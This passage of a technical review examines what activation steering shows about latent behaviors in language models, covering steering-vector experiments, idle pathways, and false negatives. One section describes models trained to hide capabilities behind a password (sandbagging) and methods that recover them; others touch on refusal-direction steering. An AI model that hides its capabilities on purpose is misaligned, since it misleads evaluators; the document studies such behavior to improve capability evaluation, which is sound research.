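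Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with counting letters, which the model could already do to some extent. For counts from 0 to 10, the original model was right 27.3% of the time, a steering vector raised this to 48.8%, and the best kind of student reached 59.8%. For counts from 11 to 15, which were not in the training data, the original model scored 0.1%, the vector 0.0% and the student 11.1%. Part of the vector's gain therefore seems specific to the range of answers in its training data, because more careful counting should have helped with slightly larger counts too.

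### Which vectors are open to this objection

Extracted vectors are the least likely to carry new content when they come from the original model and from prompts without answers. For example, the researchers computed the refusal direction from requests alone. Extracted vectors also scored low on the lookup table, which suggests that they are poor at storing entries. Vectors extracted from a fine-tuned model, such as those that Cao and colleagues took from models trained on insecure code, are more likely to carry new content.

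A vector trained on a few examples can store the answers to them, but stored answers can't explain success on a wide range of new instructions. Eight answers in French don't contain enough vocabulary and grammar to answer unrelated questions, so the model must already know French. The vector may still add a short instruction to use French, which is compatible with elicitation because only the ability has to come from the model. The evidence for elicitation is weaker when the behavior is an arbitrary connection, such as one between women's names and French, because the vector may be what adds that connection.

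The objection applies most strongly to vectors trained on thousands of examples, especially when the answers are short and the inputs fall into a few cases. Training can then cover every case, as it did with the first letters, so testing on new prompts does little to rule out that the vector stored the answers. The objection is weaker for vectors trained to solve mathematical problems, which are too varied for a table of answers to cover, although these vectors could still store a general rule about how to write a solution. For any vector trained on this much data, a better test uses cases left out of training, such as longer lists, larger counts or numbers in another form. But failure on those cases doesn't prove that the vector had stored the behavior, since the model itself may be unable to handle them.

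## Whether steering puts the model in a state it reaches by itself

Even a vector that adds no new content may not show that a behavior was "already represented". That phrase suggests that steering recreates an internal state the model enters by itself in other circumstances. The right output doesn't establish this, because a model can produce it in more than one way. For example, a steered model might write "perro" for "dog" because it is doing what it does when it translates, or because the vector makes Spanish words more probable through a process that ordinary translation never uses.

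### Editing a value the model has stored

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first built a case where they could tell whether steering puts the model in a state it reaches by itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on puzzles with eight possible states and a list of moves. Each state has a visible part and a hidden bit (0 or 1). The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. The model writes down the state after every move.

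The researchers took the token where the current hidden bit was written and edited its activation at layer 12, using differences of means, so that it matched the opposite bit. The written text stayed the same. They then looked at the next hidden bit the model predicted. In a simplified version, one move flips the bit and another leaves it alone:

| Stored bit | Next bit if the move leaves it alone | Next bit if the move flips it |
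|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (after the edit) | 1 | 0 |

An edit that only pushed the model toward answering 1 would produce 1 in both columns. If the model instead computes from the edited value, its answer depends on the move.

The model computed from the edited value. Its next bit was correct for the edited state on 80% of test items under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edited state and swapped the next move, the model's answer matched the result of the move it was given more often than that of the alternative, by 57 and 68 percentage points. They also copied in an activation from another puzzle, where a different move had led to a conflicting next bit. The model applied the current move 80 to 90% of the time instead of repeating the other puzzle's next bit.

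The result held in Mistral-7B. But the edit had no such effect on the original models or on versions fine-tuned only on final answers, so training on written-out states created this editable value. The edit also used a different vector for each state, so it isn't steering in the strict sense.

Shih and colleagues then tried a function vector, a common kind of steering vector, on the same puzzles. It combines the average outputs of the few attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that most affect a task. It produced the intended next bit on 64% of new items, not far below the 80% from the direct edit, but only 6 to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace where the direct edit had worked. The two interventions therefore produce similar outputs but change the activation in very different ways, though later layers might still convert one change into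 the other.

### Steering compared with the model's own activation

Function vectors are more often used for ordinary language tasks, so the researchers also tested one on changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and one on translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new word. They also made a version of each prompt with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that "dog" might go with "gato" (cat). They intervened only while the model processed the shuffled version.

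As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The model then preferred the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They measured the effect of each change as the average gain in the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the reference effect.

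| Change to the last token's activation | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own activation, at one layer | 1% | −2% |
| Function vector, natural size | 1% | 2% |
| Function vector, full strength | 54% | 82% |
| *Other directions, same length as the full-strength vector* | | |
| The prompt's own natural change | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change from other prompts | 61% | 9% |
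| Function vector for another task | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

Copying the model's own activation into that layer had almost no effect, which suggests that the vector did not work by recreating that activation. The vector also had almost no effect at its natural size, the distance between the model's activations on the shuffled and correct prompts. At the strength that worked, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama.

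A vector that long might change the answer whatever its direction, so the equal-length controls matter. In Llama, only the function vector for the task clearly helped. The model's natural change, stretched to the same length, did not clearly help, so the function vector isn't just an exaggerated version of that change. In Qwen, three other directions did at least as well as the function vector, including one made for a different task, so the result is poor evidence that the vector represents the past tense in particular.

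The researchers ran two more experiments to test other explanations. In the first, they added the vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them at a later one, to see whether the layers in between had turned them into a lasting task state. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vectors late in the network. In the second, they assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then switched the labels. The unsteered models' answers mostly changed with the labels, but the effect of steering didn't, so the vectors don't carry a general signal for "the correct answer".

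These results come from two settings that Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The settings differ in model, task, layer and strength, so the contrast in specificity may not be due to the difference between Qwen and Llama. Copying in one activation also leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, and the model could represent the task in those tokens or assemble it later. The chosen layers were only about a quarter of the way through each network, where the last token's activation may not yet contain much information from the examples. In that case, both the copied activation and the natural-size vector would fail there even if the model has a natural task state in a later layer.

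### What counts as natural

Refusal steering uses a more natural strength, since the vector that Arditi and colleagues added was no longer than the distance between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The vectors that Cao and colleagues took from models trained on insecure code meet this standard less well, because they had almost no effect in Qwen3.5-27B until the researchers lengthened them.

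The comparison between these cases is rough because the natural size depends on which activations the researcher compares. A shuffled prompt and a correct one contain nearly the same words, but harmful and harmless requests differ in much more than whether the model refuses them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors taken from a prompt alone, a prompt with an answer, and an answer alone. Each source can give a different average, and so a different natural size. Researchers who claim that a vector works at natural strength therefore need to state which activations they compared.

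A stricter criterion is whether any prompt could produce the steered activation exactly. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that almost surely none can. Prompts are made of separate tokens, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. If a vector moves one of those points, the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors as well as random ones. Someone could choose a vector that matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the two sequences would almost surely diverge at the next.

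This criterion is too strict to separate good steering from bad. The argument doesn't depend on the vector's length, so it applies even to a vector too short to change a single word of the output. It also assumes exact arithmetic, while real models round their numbers. Closeness would be a more useful standard, but Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of it to future work. In three small models, they compared steered activations with the activations each token in the vocabulary would produce at the same position. No token's activation was close to the steered one, and the nearest usually came from the token already in the prompt. The steered state therefore looked like a displaced version of the original state rather than the state from another prompt.

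### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that works at natural strength needn't be the direction the model uses. For a small vector v, the effect of steering is approximately J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the later layers. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, the later layers ignore v₀, and

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and the later layers output 3a. Adding either (2, 0) or (2, 9) to the activation raises the output by 6. The second vector points mostly along b, which has no effect on the output, so no test of the output can distinguish the two vectors.

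*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to show that behavior alone can't single out one steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested this claim on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two chat models. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Vectors from two different extraction methods also produced similar scores, although their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This second result is hard to interpret, because vectors this different could produce similar scores if neither had much effect.

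The perpendicular vectors did change the models' outputs considerably, and only the trait scores stayed similar. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, adding it shifted the next-token scores by 54 to 105% as much as the steering vector had. The estimate that most directions have no effect is weak, because it comes from the activations for 200 prompts, which can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions whatever the later layers do. The proof also has a gap. J(x) changes with the input, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have an effect for another.

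The weaker conclusion, that success with one vector doesn't identify the model's own representation, still holds because several vectors can produce the same measured behavior. Refusal, for example, has many working directions. This doesn't count against a definition that requires only that some vector works.

### Pathways that ordinary inputs never use

A vector can also work by activating a part of the model that is normally idle. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for patching, which replaces an activation's component along one direction with the component from another input. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input x by computing three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputting 2h₂ + h₃. The input affects the output only through h₃, because h₂ is always zero and the output doesn't depend on h₁.

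| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches give the right output. The first changes the number that normally carries the signal. The second leaves that number at 1 and changes the output through h₂ instead. This second patch works because h₁ differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ can affect the output but is the same for both inputs.

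Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, and it must supply the name "Mary". Patching one direction inside an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Replacing the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference, so the layer as a whole wasn't carrying the signal. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with an effect of 141% before the removal and 128% after. They therefore recommend working in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

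Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the removal check also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, it leaves only 20% of the effect of patching along h₃, the right direction, but 40% for h₁ + h₂, the wrong one. Rescaling what remains of each direction to length one restores the full effect of both, so the check still doesn't identify the right one. Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and that a second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts.

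The toy network shows that a correct output can come through an idle pathway, even though the check may be unreliable. Steering can produce such an output even more easily than patching. Patching along h₂ alone does nothing, because h₂ is zero for every input. With steering, the researcher chooses how much to add, and adding 2 to h₂ raises the output by 4.

How often this happens in real models is hard to measure, because nobody knows in advance which successes come through the wrong pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their normal distribution. This is sometimes harmless and sometimes activates hidden pathways, but the paper offers no general way to tell which has happened. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this problem by planting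 hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successes had depended on them.

A steering vector of natural size can still work through the wrong pathway, even when the resulting activations look normal. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", successes through a planted pathway were closer to the model's normal activations than genuine successes were, by two common measures of distance. A small, ordinary-looking change could be enough to trigger the planted pathway.

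Testing later layers was more reliable. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every neuron in those layers within its range from ordinary runs that lead to the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer then collapsed, the intervention's success had depended on abnormal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their normal range. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their values was abnormal.

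The method of finding a direction also mattered. When gradient descent searched for a direction in models with the more detectable pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task worked mainly through those pathways. On a grammar task, the share ranged from almost none to 76%. In the unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successes with difference-of-means vectors, at up to five times natural size, relied on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring for extracted vectors at moderate strength, although the test would have missed nearly all pathways that stay in range. The test also doesn't cover vectors at 26 or 77 times natural size, and both tasks involve a choice between two words.

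### Reaching a behavior and using the model's own mechanism

Whether an idle pathway counts against calling a behavior latent depends on what "latent" is meant to establish. In one view, a behavior is latent if an intervention can produce it by any route. The frozen weights turned a simple intervention into the behavior, so the pathway was in the model even if no ordinary input had ever activated it. Wu and colleagues lean toward this view and would treat a confirmed case of such a pathway as interesting evidence of latent structure, not as an illusion. This view suits the question of what someone with access to the weights could make the model do.

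In the other view, a behavior is latent only if steering engages a mechanism that the model uses by itself. This definition suits someone who wants to predict how the model behaves without steering. If a behavior appears only through a pathway that no prompt activates, there is little reason to expect it in normal use. Mishra and colleagues similarly warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect.

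The two views give different answers for Model A, the toy network that outputs ReLU(f(x) − 10 + g). In normal use g is always zero, so adding 10 to it puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. In the first view, the model has f. In the second, the answer depends on whether we mean the mechanism that computes f, which runs on every input, or the one that carries f to the output, which is never active in normal use. The claim is harder to make for the idle number h₂, because the network computes nothing there that steering could pass to the output.

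The second view requires three tests. First, the vector should work at its natural strength for a stated comparison between inputs. Second, other directions of the same length should fail, including structured ones such as vectors for other tasks, because a random direction was easy to beat in Qwen. Third, later computation should use the edited value correctly, so that changing the next operation changes the output as the value implies. Passing one test doesn't make up for failing another. Llama's translation vector was specific but far from natural in size, and the planted pathways show that small changes can also work through the wrong mechanism.

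The first test is harder to apply to trained vectors, because gradient descent sets their length and they aren't derived from a pair of natural activations. A researcher could compare a vector trained to produce French with the change in activations that a prompt asking for French causes at the same layer.

The third test requires a value with known consequences. The puzzles were designed to have one, but most behaviors don't. Refusal may allow a version of the test. If a vector makes the model represent a request as harmful, the steered model should answer yes when asked whether the request is harmful and no when asked whether it is safe. A vector that only starts a refusal would produce the same reply to both questions. For a trait such as a theatrical tone, it is much less clear how the edited value should affect later computation.

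## Behaviors a model holds that one direction fails to produce

Steering can also fail to produce a behavior that the model has. Researchers can recognize this failure only if they already know the model has the behavior. One way to be sure is to train a model to hide an ability it already has.

### Capabilities locked with a password

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to show a capability only when the prompt contained a password. Since the models have the capability, a method that can't bring it out without the password gives a false negative. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability but steering did not. The researchers also made the capability harder to recover in some models by using circuit-breaking, which trains a model to divert its internal activations from their usual course. When these models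 had to write code, only fine-tuning recovered the capability.

An evaluator who relied on steering would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do these tasks. Later work suggests that the fault lay in how the vectors were applied. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, didn't add a vector to the activations. They set each activation's extent along a direction r to a fixed value t:

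x' = x − r(r·x) + t·r

The direction r comes from the difference between mean activations in runs with and without the password, and t is the average component along r in runs with the password. Directional ablation is the special case where t is zero. Setting the component along r to t at a few layers recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions in 11 password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% in two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and 44% in a third.

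The locks behaved like a threshold. In one small Qwen model, the extent along r averaged −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose steeply. Ablation sets the value to 0, only 29% of the way, and recovered about a third of the gap on average. A steering vector that is too short would fail for the same reason, and accuracy would barely show how close it had come. However, the threshold doesn't fully explain why addition failed. Adding the whole difference of means would move the average activation by 96, well past the threshold, so the earlier attempts must also have used too little strength or the wrong layers.

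This method needs activations from the unlocked model, which an evaluator without the password doesn't have. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) instead found directions using 40 questions and their correct answers. Average accuracy on new grade-school science questions rose from 5% to 85% across six locked models, compared with 88% for fine-tuning. Guessing among four choices would give 25%, so the locked models that averaged 5% must have been detecting many of the right answers and avoiding them.

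The new directions were nearly perpendicular to those computed from the unlocked models, and they worked on two locks where the unlocked-model directions had failed. A vector can therefore fail even when it comes from activations recorded while the model was showing the behavior.

### A failed search and a missing vector

When steering fails, either no suitable vector exists or the search missed it. Gröger and colleagues show how often a search can miss. They compared trained vectors, which scored 0.68 on average, with extracted vectors, which scored 0.17. For extraction, they tried three methods, each at the best single layer and at every layer, and kept the best of the six results in each run. They chose it by test score, which favors extraction.

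Two of their nine behaviors were arbitrary tables that no model could have held beforehand. These are the results for the other seven:

| Behavior | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Copying the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Returning the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Conditional echo | 0.78 | 0.23 |

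The averages for these seven are 0.63 and, for the extracted vectors, 0.16. Excluding bullet points lowers the extracted vectors' average to less than 0.04. A researcher who tried only extraction might have concluded that these models couldn't write French or copy a sentence.

The scores for French and the personas measure overlap with a reference answer, relative to the unsteered model, so 0.43 doesn't mean 43% of the answers were in French. An extracted vector might produce pirate talk in words the reference doesn't use. But the gap was just as large on AxBench, where a judge model checked for the concept itself, so differences in wording probably don't explain the gap.

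Extraction can fail by picking up a second trait along with the intended one. Gröger and colleagues found that their vectors for traits such as French lost half their effect when rotated 44° toward a random direction, but a rotation of only 26° toward another trait's vector had the same result. An extracted vector that contains half as much of a second trait as of the intended one is already 27° away from the intended direction, if the two traits are at right angles.

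A researcher who doubles the intervention's strength at each step could also miss the most effective strengths, because a trained vector keeps 90% of its effect only within a 1.7-fold range of lengths. Doubling would still find a weaker version of the behavior, since the vector keeps half its effect over about a threefold range.

### Backtracking before and after reasoning training

A vector may also fail to produce a behavior because the model has only part of what the behavior needs. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they often backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from the base model Llama-3.1-8B.

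They had the reasoning model write 300 solutions and used a third language model to mark where it backtracked. They then ran both models on these solutions, averaged each model's activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking point, and subtracted that model's average over the solutions as a whole. The resulting vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The effect on the reasoning model was larger than that of random noise or of vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, although noise alone made it write "wait" somewhat more often. At the layer where steering worked best, the base model's vector didn't directly raise the scores of words such as "wait", so it must work through later layers.

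A model can therefore represent something without being able to act on it. In the earlier toy example, the later layers output 3a and ignored the activation's other number, b. If fine-tuning changed them to output 3a + 2b, adding to b would start to change the output, even though the activation had always contained b. Ward and colleagues have shown that the base model represents something that backtracking later uses, but not that backtracking is latent in the base model by the steering definition.

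It is still unclear what that something is. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals that work together, because it is active in many contexts and its activity doesn't reliably track backtracking. They also measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which would miss any backtracking the base model expressed with different words. The study covers only one pair of models, and a trained vector might have produced backtracking in the base model even though the extracted ones did not.

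In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained vectors for base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with one vector for each of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. They used the matching reasoning model to choose which vector to add and at which tokens. The vectors changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on three sets of math problems by −1.6, +0.8 and −3.6 percentage points, while the reasoning model scored about 50 to 65 points higher than the base model. This more thorough search therefore also failed, though Venhoff and colleagues caution that the way they trained the vectors may be the cause.

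The vectors recovered about 76% of the improvement on average for four Qwen base models whose reasoning versions were trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 11% for four models trained to imitate another model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation can add new ones.

### Behaviors that depend on timing

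In the models trained by reinforcement learning, Venhoff and colleagues steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. When they chose the tokens at random, recovery fell from about 77% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and fell below zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Adding one vector to every token would presumably also do badly, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that the base model lacked the steps, when it only failed to use them at the right time.

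The timing came from a model that could already solve the problems, so the timing itself may have conveyed part of the solution. Choosing among 15 vectors conveys up to 3.9 bits, so 30 choices could convey more than 100 bits, which is more than enough for a numerical answer. But steering with random vectors at the chosen tokens made the base models worse, so the timing alone isn't enough. The timing also doesn't always have to come from outside the model. Sinii and colleagues recovered much of the benefit of reinforcement learning with vectors that were the same for every token, so the frozen model must have determined when they were used.

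Prompts also affect some tokens more than others. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates this by steering along one direction with a strength estimated for each token from the activations. This worked better than ordinary steering, but it did worse than prompting on a benchmark of complex instructions, where one direction was not enough at any strength. The models could follow those instructions when prompted, so this doesn't show that they lacked the ability.

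A constant vector can sometimes produce a behavior that depends on the input. The conditional echo task requires the model to respond differently in different cases, and trained vectors scored 0.78 on it. According to the constant-vector argument, this is possible because the frozen model can supply the condition. The intervention can fail when the model doesn't connect the vector to the right condition, or when extraction averages out the condition.

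### Writing styles that steering misses

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To build each vector, they told the model to write in a certain style and kept only the answers that a judge model scored above 50 out of 100 for that style. From the average activation for these answers, they subtracted the average for answers without the style. Each model had therefore produced every style when asked, so a failure to steer toward one is a false negative.

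Six preferences were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least effective in both: rhyme, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer form, the third person and if-then statements. Others differed by model. Steering toward emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true of onomatopoeia.

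Subbiah and colleagues note that the successful styles tend to affect the whole text, while a style like rhyme matters mainly at the end of each line. Averaging over tokens weakens the steering vector for such a style. Suppose a line has ten tokens, and writing in rhyme changes the activation by 10 units at the last token and not at all at the others. The average change is 1 unit, so the vector is a tenth as long as the change it should reproduce. Steering then adds this vector to all ten tokens, though only the last one needs it.

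The search covered only two layers and judged each setting on answers to five questions, so some failures might disappear with more tuning. The vectors' performance also depended on the task. The vector for tweets was one of the weakest on general questions but worked much better when the model summarized forum posts. The vectors for the second person and for headings lost much of their effect on summaries and emails.

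Combining vectors caused further failures. Steering toward two styles at once lowered the average style score by 16 to 40 points compared with steering toward each separately. With four styles, most methods of combining the vectors produced no overall sign of the styles. This is partly because averaging two vectors at right angles halves the push toward each style. Applying both at full strength at different layers avoids this, but it reduced coherence to 41 out of 100 in Qwen and 48 in Llama. A behavior made up of several traits can therefore fail a steering test even if a vector exists for each trait.

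### Examples that point in different directions

A difference of means works best when every example calls for a similar change. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how similar the changes were in 36 datasets about a model's attitudes and personality, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the behavior. For each dataset, Braun computed a vector in Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

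The vectors made the intended answer more likely on average, but they made it less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

The vectors worked better in datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. To see why, take two differences, (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both have length 5, but their average is (3, 0), with length 3, because the second components cancel. Each has a cosine of 0.6 with the average, and 0.6 × 5 = 3. In general, if all the differences have length L, the steering vector has length

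L × (average cosine between the differences and the vector)

In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below 0.25.

This also means that Braun's weaker vectors were shorter, so at the standard strength they pushed the activations less. That explains some of the difference in average effect, but not the answers that moved the wrong way, since shortening a small push reduces its effect without reversing it.

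When a concept needs more than one dimension, the changes a researcher averages to find a direction can cancel completely. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week evenly around a circle, and a researcher wants one vector that moves each day to the next. The seven steps between days form a closed loop, so their average is zero. No other constant vector at that site would work either, because days on opposite sides of the circle have to move in nearly opposite directions. The model may still be able to name the next day, and a vector might work at another site, such as where the model represents how many days to count forward.

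Changing the prompts used to build the vectors didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or solved examples. Vectors for the same behavior had cosines as low as 0.07 with each other, yet all seven kinds pushed 29 to 43% of answers the wrong way, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that the failures come mainly from how the model represents the behavior. The evidence is a correlation in one model, and a trained vector might still work where all seven vectors computed by averaging fail.

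Braun also reports that a linear classifier could completely separate the two kinds of answer even in a dataset where steering worked badly. This doesn't show that the model represented the distinction clearly, because Braun fitted and tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than data points, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even ones chosen at random.

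### How much a failure counts

If a test succeeds with probability s when the model has the behavior and probability f when it doesn't, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the behavior by s/f, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f).

Of the seven behaviors compared, extraction clearly succeeded only on bullet points, which suggests an s of about 1/7. The other values in this table are illustrative assumptions. Trained vectors get a higher f because they can add new content to the model. Both rows start from even odds.

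| Test | s | f | Chance after success | Chance after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted vector | 0.14 | 0.01 | 93% | 46% |
| Trained vector | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% | 11% |

When an extracted vector fails, the chance that the model has the behavior barely changes, falling from 50% to 46%. A success is much more informative. With trained vectors, a failure can be more informative than a success, because a thorough search seldom misses a behavior the model has but may succeed by adding one it lacks. A researcher can so learn more from using both kinds of vector than from repeating either one. The chance that an extracted vector produces a behavior the model has, s, also varies with the behavior. It is probably much lower for rhyme than for bullet points, so a failed attempt at rhyme should count for less.

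### Adding prompts and light fine-tuning

Prompting is the simplest check on a failed steering vector. If a short instruction with no examples produces the behavior, the model has it, even though steering failed. This happened with Bas and Novak's public figures and with the screenplays that Subbiah and colleagues' models wrote on request.

Prompting can also fail to produce behaviors a model holds. Gröger and colleagues tested the OLMo-2-7B chat model on 100 behaviors, each a language, writing system or output format. Prompts with two example answers produced 82 of them, while trained vectors produced 88 to 93 and LoRA produced 90 to 91. At an earlier stage of chat training, the same kind of prompt had produced 91. Since the vectors and LoRA still worked, the later training probably made the model less likely to copy bare examples but didn't remove the behaviors.

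Fine-tuning finds behaviors that both of the other methods miss, but it can also teach, as it did on the early OLMo checkpoint where LoRA succeeded and vectors mostly failed. It is more informative when the examples are too few to teach the behavior and the test goes well beyond them. The three methods together give several patterns:

| Prompt | Vector | Light fine-tuning | Most likely explanation |
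|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Works | The model has the behavior, and the vector or site was unsuitable |
| Fails | Works | Works | Prompts don't reach the behavior, or the vector added content |
| Fails | Fails | Works with a few examples | The model has the behavior but hides it or needs a change that varies with the input |
| Fails | Fails | Works only with many examples | Fine-tuning taught at least part of the behavior |
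| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model lacks the behavior, or something blocks all three methods |

Hofstätter and colleagues' results suggest that combining techniques elicits more from a model than using them one at a time, so a vector that fails alone is worth testing again with a helpful prompt.

The failure of three elicitation methods doesn't prove that a behavior is absent. Le and colleagues built a circuit-broken model, and none of their fixed changes to its activations restored the hidden capability. Trained input vectors, which act like an optimized prompt, recovered at most 2% of it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. But with the password, the model still answered almost as well as it had before the circuit-breaking.
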